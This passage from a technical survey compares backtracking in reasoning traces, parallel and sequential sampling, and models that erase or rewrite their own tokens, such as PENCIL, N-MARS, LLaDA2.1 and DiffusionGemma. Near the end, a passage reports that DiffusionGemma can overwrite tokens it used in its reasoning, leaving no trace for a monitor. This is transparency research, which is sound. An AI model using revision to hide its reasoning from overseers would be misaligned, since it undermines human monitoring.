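| Arc 1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc 1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
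| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking, with none needed for Arc 1D, one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku. The result is clearest for Countdown, where one backtrack beat none by more than 20 points in all three models and was also best in a later test with Qwen3.5-2B. More backtracks reduced the benefit, probably because each one also gives the model a mistake to imitate.

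The best number of backtracks for Sudoku is much less certain. The smallest Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, which suggests that training sometimes failed altogether. Llama's scores with one, five and ten backtracks differ by only 3.5 points. Three tasks are also too few to establish a general rule about difficulty, though the results fit Qin and colleagues' finding that long traces are more useful for Sudoku than for Countdown.

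### Short and long traces for the same question

In larger reasoning models, the length of a trace gives some indication of whether its answer is right. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, generated 20 traces for each question and compared the answers from the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table shows average accuracy on three math competitions with 30 problems each:

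| Model | Random trace | Longest | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 47.7% | 28.9% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.5% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.9% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.2% | 58.9% | 83.3% |

The shortest traces beat the longest by up to 34.5 percentage points. This comparison is between traces of the same question, unlike the averages for bursts of backtracking, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

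Cutting a model's traces short wouldn't necessarily improve its results, since the extra length may result from an early error. Harder questions also need more text. For the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, correct traces averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the questions and 14,400 on the hardest third.

Hassid and colleagues tested how trace length affects training by training a 32-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,000 traces. The model scored 57.9% on the math problems when trained on the shortest of ten traces for each question, compared with 56.3% for random traces and 56.0% for the longest. Short traces therefore seem slightly better for training, but the gain is far smaller than the gaps in the table.

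The best trace length also depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models benefit from long traces on hard tasks, while others do better with short ones at any difficulty. It links the difference to the reinforcement learning method used in training.

### Combining the two methods

A program can run several reasoning traces in parallel and stop the less promising ones early. Hassid and colleagues treat longer traces as less promising. Their program starts k traces together, stops the rest as soon as m have finished, and takes a majority vote among those m. With m = 3, this was more accurate than ordinary majority voting at every budget and up to 33% faster. With m = 1, it matched ordinary majority voting with up to 40% fewer tokens, but for three of the four models ordinary majority voting was better with many attempts.

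Liao and colleagues select traces by how they begin. They sample 64 beginnings of 512 tokens each and rate them with a reward model, a second network trained to score reasoning. The reasoning model continues only the best 16, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Many reward models can't process more than about 4,000 tokens, so they can score a beginning but not a complete trace of 30,000 tokens.

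For Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, 64 full traces took 766,000 tokens per question. Sixteen full traces take about 192,000 tokens and the 48 discarded beginnings add 25,000, which together is 28% of the original number. Accuracy stayed at 83.3%. Across four models and four sets of problems, the method cut token use by just over 70% and changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.1 points.

Some of this reduction probably comes simply from running fewer traces, because the benefit of voting levels off as attempts are added. The reward model also needs enough text to score, and accuracy fell when the beginnings were only 256 tokens long.

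### Depth, checking and correlation

Long traces have the greatest advantage when a solution has many stages and the model can keep the ones it has finished. Suppose a task has s stages and each try at a stage succeeds with probability p. An independent attempt succeeds only if it gets every stage right, so solving the task takes 1/pˢ attempts on average. A trace that keeps each finished stage takes s/p tries at single stages on average. With p = 0.1, a two-stage task takes 100 independent attempts or 20 single-stage tries, and a four-stage task takes 10,000 attempts or 40 tries.

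Qin and colleagues tested the effect of depth by joining two Countdown puzzles, so that the model had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The advantage of parallel sampling shrank and in some cases reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. This reduced the advantage of the long trace for the 38-million-parameter model, but the results for a smaller model were unclear.

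The model can also use the intermediate target to check whether it has finished the first stage. In Sudoku, a wrong digit may not cause a contradiction until many cells later, so the model can't always identify which part of its work to keep.

A theorem in *Let Me Think!* (2025) compares one long trace with many short ones on the task of determining which points in a network are connected. The long trace's length grows polynomially with the size of the network, while the short traces have constant length. Under a standard assumption about the limits of shallow circuits, the number of short traces needed to match the long one grows faster than any polynomial. This is an extreme case because real parallel attempts are usually much longer, so the theorem shows that one long trace can have an enormous advantage, but not how large the advantage is in practice.

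The cost of checking can also decide which method is cheaper. If one attempt costs A, one check costs C and attempts succeed with probability p, the average cost of finding a right answer is

(A + C) / p

Suppose a short attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a long trace costs eight times as much to generate but succeeds 50% of the time. If a short attempt costs A and checking an answer costs C, getting one correct answer costs 10A + 10C on average with short attempts and 16A + 2C with long traces. Long traces are therefore cheaper when a check costs more than three quarters as much as a short attempt. Short attempts are better when a program can check answers almost for free, but if an expert has to check each answer, it is worth having the model reject bad candidates in its trace first.

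Parallel sampling also works less well when attempts often fail in the same way, such as when the model misreads the question every time. Experiments suggest that letting the model read its earlier answers often makes it less likely to try something new, even though it could use them to avoid repeating itself.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer the same question up to eight times in a row, with earlier answers in the prompt. Independent attempts did better on both math and programming problems. Voting among the successive answers didn't close the gap. The length of the prompt didn't cause the gap either, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower the accuracy of independent attempts.

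The main cause seems to be that the models explored less. They wrote much shorter reasoning traces when they could see earlier answers, and their new answers were more alike than independent ones. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave almost the same wrong solution twice in a row, answering 147 both times when the right answer was 735.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) found that 53.8% of runs that revised earlier answers got stuck within four rounds, reaching a group of similar answers and rarely leaving it. This is harmless if the answers are right, but at least 7.7% of the groups where runs ended held wrong answers to problems that the same model solved in another run.

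Switching at random among three different models made runs 21.2 percentage points less likely to get stuck early. The mixed runs reached a correct answer at some point on 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts from the same three models. Switching also led runs away from right answers, so final accuracy improved, by about two points, only when the researchers balanced switching with more use of the strongest model.

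Successive answers can also catch up with independent ones when the model gets new information from outside. In Gu and colleagues' programming experiments, this happened for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when they received the errors from every test, including the hidden tests used for grading. A 7-billion-parameter model still did better with independent attempts.

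## Generators that can delete or rewrite their own tokens

Some generators keep the useful part of a text and delete or rewrite the rest. A long trace, by contrast, keeps every failed step, and independent attempts share no work with each other. In theory, deleting and rewriting lets a model solve much harder problems within the same context window, but most experiments so far have used puzzles or small models.

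### Why a growing trace runs out of room

The theory compares two classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, regardless of the number of steps. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, because each step can use only a limited amount of new memory. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

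A model limited to polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, because each token takes a polynomial amount of computation and so the whole trace does too. Each step also uses a little more memory, which is never freed.

A computation can run much longer if it can overwrite its memory. Eight cells that each hold 0 or 1 can form 256 patterns, so a computation that overwrites them can take up to 256 steps before it returns to an earlier pattern. If it can write to each cell only once, it fills them all after eight steps.

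Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, give an autoregressive model reusable memory. The model learns to write three markers. One opens a piece of working, one divides the working from its result, and one closes the piece. As soon as the closing marker appears, a program applies this rule:

context, opening marker, working, dividing marker, result, closing marker → context, result

In the Countdown puzzle with the target 49, the working could be the failed attempts to finish from 70, and the result could be "starting with 7 × 10 fails". The program would delete the attempts but keep the result, which could still make the model less likely to try 7 × 10 again. A model can also nest one piece of working inside another, as one function in a computer program can call another.

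Yang and colleagues prove that this is enough to use memory efficiently. If a computation takes T steps and S cells of memory, a fixed transformer can reproduce it with a number of tokens proportional to T and a context proportional to S. In the proof, the model waits until the text is more than twice as long as its current state, then replaces the text with that state. Writing out the state only at these points increases the total number of tokens by at most a constant factor, whereas doing so after every step would take about S × T tokens.

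The method can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE with a context of polynomial length. Erasing tokens saves memory, but the method may still need to generate exponentially many of them, so hard problems can still take a long time. The theorem shows only that suitable network weights exist, not that training will find them.

One test problem was to decide whether statements such as "there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true" are true. This problem is among the hardest in PSPACE. A simple algorithm tries both values of each variable in turn. With ten variables, the full record of such a search took up to 151,661 tokens, but with erasing the context never exceeded 649 tokens.

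The researchers also trained a 25-million-parameter network on Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about a row of houses determine who owns the fish. With five houses, it was right 97% of the time when it could erase tokens and 25% of the time, close to guessing, when it couldn't. However, both versions had a context window of 2,048 tokens, and a full trace for such a puzzle can take 151,192, so the trace often didn't fit without erasing. With three houses, both versions scored 99%. The experiment therefore shows how much erasing helps in a small window, but not that a long trace fails when it fits.

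### Writing in any order is not enough

A diffusion language model fills in or refines many positions of a text over several passes, not strictly from left to right. In the most common kind, the masked diffusion model, the text starts as a row of mask tokens, which stand for empty positions. In each pass, the network predicts all the missing tokens from the text on both sides, and a program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence.

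Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, prove that letting a model fill in positions in any order, one per pass, doesn't by itself enable it to solve more problems. A comparable left-to-right model can list the same steps, such as "position 5: 7" and then "position 2: 4", because attention can look up these entries wherever they appear. This result applies to models that can write out their working; without written working, inserting tokens does help, as the example of two primes and their product showed.

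A masked model can save time by filling in several positions at once. It needs only about log n passes to determine whether two points in a network of n points are connected. But it can fill each position only once, so a model with S positions has at most S useful passes. Each pass takes on the order of S² operations, for a total of at most about S³. A masked model with polynomially many positions is therefore limited to problems in P, just like an autoregressive model with a polynomially long trace.

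To lift this limit, Yang and colleagues add three operations. The model can turn a written token back into a mask, insert a new mask, or delete a mask. The network needs only three extra outputs per position to signal these changes. Because positions can now be reused, the model can solve every problem in PSPACE with polynomially many of them. The researchers call this any-process generation and tested it on Sudoku:

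| Model | Parameters | Training puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no guidance on order | 42 million | 1.8 million | 9.73% |
| Autoregressive, trained with an order for the cells | 42 million | 1.8 million | 87.18% |
| Masked diffusion, basic | 6 million | 1.8 million | 6.88% |
| Masked diffusion, clearest cell first | 6 million | 1.8 million | 89.49% |
| Any-process generation | 1.2 million | 100 | 99.28% |

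The "clearest" cell is the one with the largest gap in probability between its two most likely digits. A good order greatly raised the scores of both older kinds of model. The theorem gives order no advantage, but it is about what a network can compute, not what it learns easily from examples.

Training on only 100 puzzles is less surprising than it looks, because each puzzle provides many separate steps to learn from. The figures for the other models come from an earlier study, and none of those models appears to write out a search with failed attempts, unlike Qin and colleagues' Sudoku model. The table therefore shows that being able to revise a cell helps, but not whether erasing works better than backtracking in a trace.

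Deletion can also make an algorithm simpler. To check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, a model can repeatedly look at the first two digits, delete any 0s, and delete both digits if they are 1s. Given 1101, it deletes 11 to leave 01, then deletes the 0 to leave 1, so the count of 1s is odd. A network with about 200 parameters learned this rule from strings of length two and applied it without error to strings of any length.

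### Can a trace imitate editing?

A model can correct an earlier entry in its trace by appending a new one, but this becomes difficult when the entries are edits to a text. Suppose a model logs edits such as "insert a token at position 3" and "delete the token at position 7". To find which token is now at position 40, it must account for every earlier insertion and deletion, because each one shifts the tokens after it.

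Yang and colleagues prove, under assumptions from complexity theory, that some editing processes are too hard for any autoregressive transformer of fixed depth to follow in a log of edits. They also tested this with models that had to disconnect two points in a graph by removing as few edges as possible. Autoregressive models that wrote their edits as a log were right 90.32% of the time for graphs with four points, 43.04% with five and 0.30% with six. A model that edited the graph directly was right 99.92% of the time with ten points.

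An autoregressive model can get around the problem by writing out the current state from time to time. The line "Back to 3, 7, 8, 10" in the Countdown trace does this, although Yang and colleagues consider such traces too contrived for practical training. Restating the state takes few tokens there because it is only four numbers, but restating a thousand-line program after every change would take many. Real editing is therefore most useful when the object is large and each change is small.

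### Erasing the most recent tokens

The simplest kind of revision removes tokens from the end of the text. *Non-Monotonic Autoregressive Sequence Model* (2026) introduces N-MARS, a model that can generate an erase token to retract the token before it. Because the model itself controls when to erase, it first has to learn to recognize its own errors. The training examples pair a model's wrong tokens with the correct text, as in "17 × 6 = 112, erase, 102".

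Ordinary training on this example would also teach the model to write 112. N-MARS avoids this by keeping the wrong token in the context but leaving it out of the training objective, so the model learns to predict "erase" after 112 but not to predict 112 itself. Reinforcement learning then rewards successful corrections and penalizes failed ones, so that the model doesn't erase at random. Cai and colleagues found that too many backtracks in the training traces can lower accuracy, which suggests why random erasing is worth preventing.

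The idea of letting a model delete its own tokens is older than reasoning models. SequenceMatch, a method described in the collection *Reinforcement Learning*, had a backspace action for removing a token that made the text unlike the training data. A reset token removes more text at once. When a draft becomes unsafe, the model writes the token, and everything before it in the answer is discarded.

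A separate verifier can also determine when to erase tokens. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) use one that estimates after each token whether the text so far can still be completed correctly. If the verifier predicts that it can't, a program erases the last few tokens and has the model write them again, this time always choosing the most probable token.

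Checking an unfinished text saves work because the generator can keep the correct tokens and redo only the wrong ones. If the only acceptable text is a string of 20 zeros and the model picks each digit by a coin toss, checking every token with a perfect verifier cuts the average number of tokens generated from about 21 million to 40.

The method distorts the probabilities in the same way as forcing the last word of a text. For example, if a string of three random binary digits must contain at least one zero, the verifier can't reject anything until the third digit, when it changes 111 to 110. The string 110 therefore comes up twice as often as any other. This hardly matters for a proof or a program, since one correct text is enough.

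In their first experiment, Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer to write strings of 32 correctly nested brackets. They then gave it unusual beginnings on which it had made a mistake. With ordinary sampling, it completed 33.1% of these correctly. Erasing one token once raised this to 36.6%, and erasing eight raised it to 79.0%. With a trained verifier and up to four erasures of six tokens each, accuracy reached 92.1%. Erasing more tokens helps partly because the error may have started before it became visible, but it also removes more of the unusual beginning that had misled the model.

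The benefit was smaller on 10,000 new beginnings not selected for failure. Errors fell from 240 to 179 when the sampler left out very improbable tokens, and from 462 to 200 when it didn't. The verifier was only a single layer of weights, trained on 792 examples, that read the transformer's internal states. This fits the evidence that a model's states often contain signs of an error before the text does.

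The researchers also had CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, write test cases for a simple Python function. The share of distinct, correct test cases rose from 66.0% to 71.4%. With a verifier that gave random scores, the share was 66.3%, so random erasing doesn't explain the gain. But the baseline's standard error was 4.2 percentage points, so the gain could still be largely due to chance.

### Rewriting a short window

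In Corrector Sampling, Gat and colleagues let a model revise a token after generating the next one. The model first writes two tokens as usual. It then predicts the first token again from the earlier text and the second token, then predicts the second again. If it has written "a" and then "apple", it can change "a" to "an". In the main experiments, the model accepted a new token only if that token's probability was above 0.9.

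The method needs a model that can predict a token from its successor. Gat and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model normally on 900 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with some neighboring tokens swapped. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model normally on all 1,000 billion.

Averaged over nine coding and math benchmarks, the normal model scored 28.3%. The new model scored 29.8% without revising any tokens and 30.5% with the number of revisions that worked best, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the changed training and one-third from replacing tokens.

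A window of two tokens is also very short. The researchers tried three tokens and saw no practical benefit. In the running example, the token after "17 × 6 = 112" may be only a comma, which gives no evidence about whether the product is right. By the time a later step reveals the error, 112 has left the window and can no more be changed than in ordinary generation.

*Reflection-Window Decoding* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide when to rewrite tokens and needs no additional training. When the entropy of the next-token probabilities stays above a threshold for four tokens in a row, a program removes those tokens and uses beam search to find a more probable replacement. On a test of general knowledge, this affected 3.5% to 5.5% of the tokens.

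The trigger follows from a theorem that if greedy decoding misses the most probable text of a given length, then at some later point no continuation will have a probability close to 1. Uncertainty can therefore be a delayed sign of a bad choice. But it can also mean there are several good ways to continue, so the program will sometimes rewrite text that was fine.

Compared with ordinary random sampling, the method raised the average score on the knowledge test by 0.64 to 2.76 percentage points in four models. Much of this gain may come from replacing random choices with probable ones. For Phi-3, the model with the largest gain, greedy decoding scored 78.14% alone and 78.15% with the rewriting method. In open-ended conversations, however, GPT-4o as a judge preferred the rewritten answers to greedy ones, with a win rate of 66.7%, compared with 46.3% for full beam search.

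The method also aims only to find a more probable text, not to correct mistakes, so it can keep a wrong answer if the model gives that answer a high probability.

### Diffusion models that edit written tokens

Basic masked diffusion models can't revise their tokens either. Once the model replaces a mask with a token, the token stays. This is a problem because the model fills several positions at once and samples each one independently. If the next two words are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

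Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, let a model with up to 100 billion parameters edit such errors. In each pass, the network gives its most probable token v for every position, and the program applies two rules:

- If the position is empty, write v if its probability is above the first threshold.
- If the position holds another token, replace it with v if its probability is above the second threshold.

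The model learns to restore the original text from versions with masked tokens and versions with random tokens in place of the correct ones.

Editing mainly makes the model faster. If the model can correct a token later, the first threshold can be lower, and it can fill in more positions per pass. The previous version of the large model averaged 72.43% on 33 benchmarks and wrote 3.08 tokens per pass. LLaDA2.1's fast mode wrote 5.93 tokens per pass, almost twice as many, and scored 72.34%. Its careful mode wrote 3.64 tokens per pass and scored 73.54%. This accuracy gain of about one point is small, and editing may not account for all of it because the two versions also differ in training.

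To edit a token, the model must be confident in the replacement, which can be difficult while the surrounding text is still wrong. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes turning a doubtful token back into a mask instead. The token then no longer influences its neighbors, and the model can fill the gap later, when more of the text has settled.

LLaDA2.1 writes text in blocks, and in the basic setting it can't change a finished block. Bie and colleagues also tested a version that goes back to earlier blocks after writing new ones. This version scored higher, especially on reasoning and coding, but was somewhat slower.

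### An answer that changes after the reasoning

DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model from Google, can revise tokens within a block of text. It has 26 billion parameters and uses the architecture of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model of the same size. It writes text in blocks called canvases, each of which starts as random tokens. After each pass, a program keeps the tokens the model is fairly certain of and replaces the others with new random ones. Any token in the canvas, including those kept, can still change in the next pass.

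In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state the answer before its reasoning. An autoregressive model without a reasoning trace would have to commit to a number before working it out. After four passes, DiffusionGemma's top prediction for the answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it completed its reasoning, which calculates the square roots of 400 and 800, and then changed the answer to 8. This is correct, because the squares strictly between 400 and 800 are those of 21 to 28.

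Earlier, the model had given some probability to a two-digit answer, most likely 12. The extra digit would shift the rest of the sentence by one position, and the predictions briefly mixed the shifted and unshifted versions. DiffusionGemma can hold such alternatives because each pass gives the next one both the tokens themselves and a weighted blend of the probable tokens at every position.

The correction doesn't always happen. Sometimes the model settled on an answer before the reasoning was complete and then couldn't change it. This was common when the right answer needed a different number of tokens, but it also happened when the lengths matched. Engels and colleagues suggest that the model has to remain uncertain about the answer until the reasoning has settled. A wrong answer and a sentence that repeats it may also reinforce each other, since the network predicts each from the other.

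These are individual examples, and Engels and colleagues say that how often this happens is an open question. The model can correct tokens only within the current canvas, which held 256 tokens in their tests. When a canvas is finished, its tokens become part of the prompt for the next one and can no longer change.

Revising tokens can also hide how a model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in the digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold", leaving no sign of the 3 in the final text. A correction in a reasoning trace leaves the rejected token visible. In broader tests, however, a second model could infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's.

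### Changing an answer before writing it

A model can also revise its internal states before it writes anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeatedly passes its internal state through the same four layers. Its developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so the model can answer after any of them. This let Cui and Ye read its preferred answer after each of 30 repetitions.

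Cui and Ye used 260 questions with four possible answers each and repeated every question with the answers in 25 different orders. One question asked how to classify starfish, given that they aren't fish. The model first favored "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions, and then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

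In 72% of the changes, the model abandoned a superficial match, the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It also took 54% more steps to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated, so it seems to use more computation on harder choices.

The new answer was correct in 52% of the changes. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with backtracking than in the others, which would put the others at about 39%. They compared different cases and didn't test what happens when the model is prevented from changing its answer. Their breakdown of abandoned answers includes only wrong options, so it doesn't show how often the model abandoned a correct one.

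This kind of revision happens before the model samples a token, so there is no wrong token to remove. Each repetition can overwrite the result of the previous one. But once the model samples a token, it can't change it, just like any other autoregressive model, even if a mistake becomes clear only in a later sentence.

### What revision costs

Most of these methods need training examples that show when to revise, and such examples are scarce. PENCIL's examples came from running algorithms that mark every finished piece of working. Such algorithms exist for logic puzzles, but nobody has one that marks which paragraphs of an essay or a proof attempt are no longer needed. Random wrong tokens, as in LLaDA2.1, are easy to produce but may be poor practice, since models correct planted errors far more readily than their own. N-MARS comes closer to real use by training on errors that a model actually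 made. Yang and colleagues, who developed any-process generation, suggest using the revision histories of code, articles and proofs, which record what people deleted.

Revision also interferes with the key-value cache, which relies on earlier states never changing. Erasing the end of a text only requires the program to drop the last cache entries. PENCIL requires slightly more work, because the model wrote the result while the working was still visible. After deleting the working, the program has to recompute the result's states, which also removes any influence the deleted text had on those states.

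Changing a token in the middle of a text takes more computation, since every state that depended on the old token is then out of date. In a diffusion model where each position can attend to all others, this affects the whole block, so the network has to process the block again in every pass. DiffusionGemma typically takes 12 to 16 passes per canvas and processes each position that many times, while an autoregressive model processes each new token once. Freezing finished blocks limits the recomputation because their states can be cached, but the model then can't revise a finished block, just as an autoregressive model can't revise a sampled token.

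Despite the repeated work, diffusion models can be faster. An autoregressive model must read its weights from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A diffusion model works on many tokens each time it reads the weights. According to Google's *diffusiongemma the developer guide*, DiffusionGemma generates text up to four times as fast on a graphics processor.

However, DiffusionGemma's answers are less accurate than those of the autoregressive Gemma 4 of the same size. NVIDIA's model page, *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT*, reports that DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% on the 2026 AIME and Gemma 4 scored 88.3%. On MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they scored 77.6% and 82.6%. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

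This comparison doesn't show that revision is harmful. Google designed DiffusionGemma for speed, and Engels and colleagues found that it wrote shorter reasoning traces than Gemma 4 in all of their monitoring tests. But being able to rewrite a canvas clearly didn't make up for the other differences. LLaDA2.1's careful mode averaged 73.54%, slightly above the 73.09% of an autoregressive Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, but that version of Qwen3 didn't write long reasoning traces. Bie and colleagues note that autoregressive models can correct errors through extended reasoning.

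As of late 2026, there seems to be no published result in which a model that deletes or rewrites its tokens matches the strongest models that reason in long traces. The two approaches can be combined, as in DiffusionGemma, which spreads its reasoning over many canvases. It can replace a wrong number within a canvas, but if it notices the error only in the next canvas, it has to write a correction, as an autoregressive model does.
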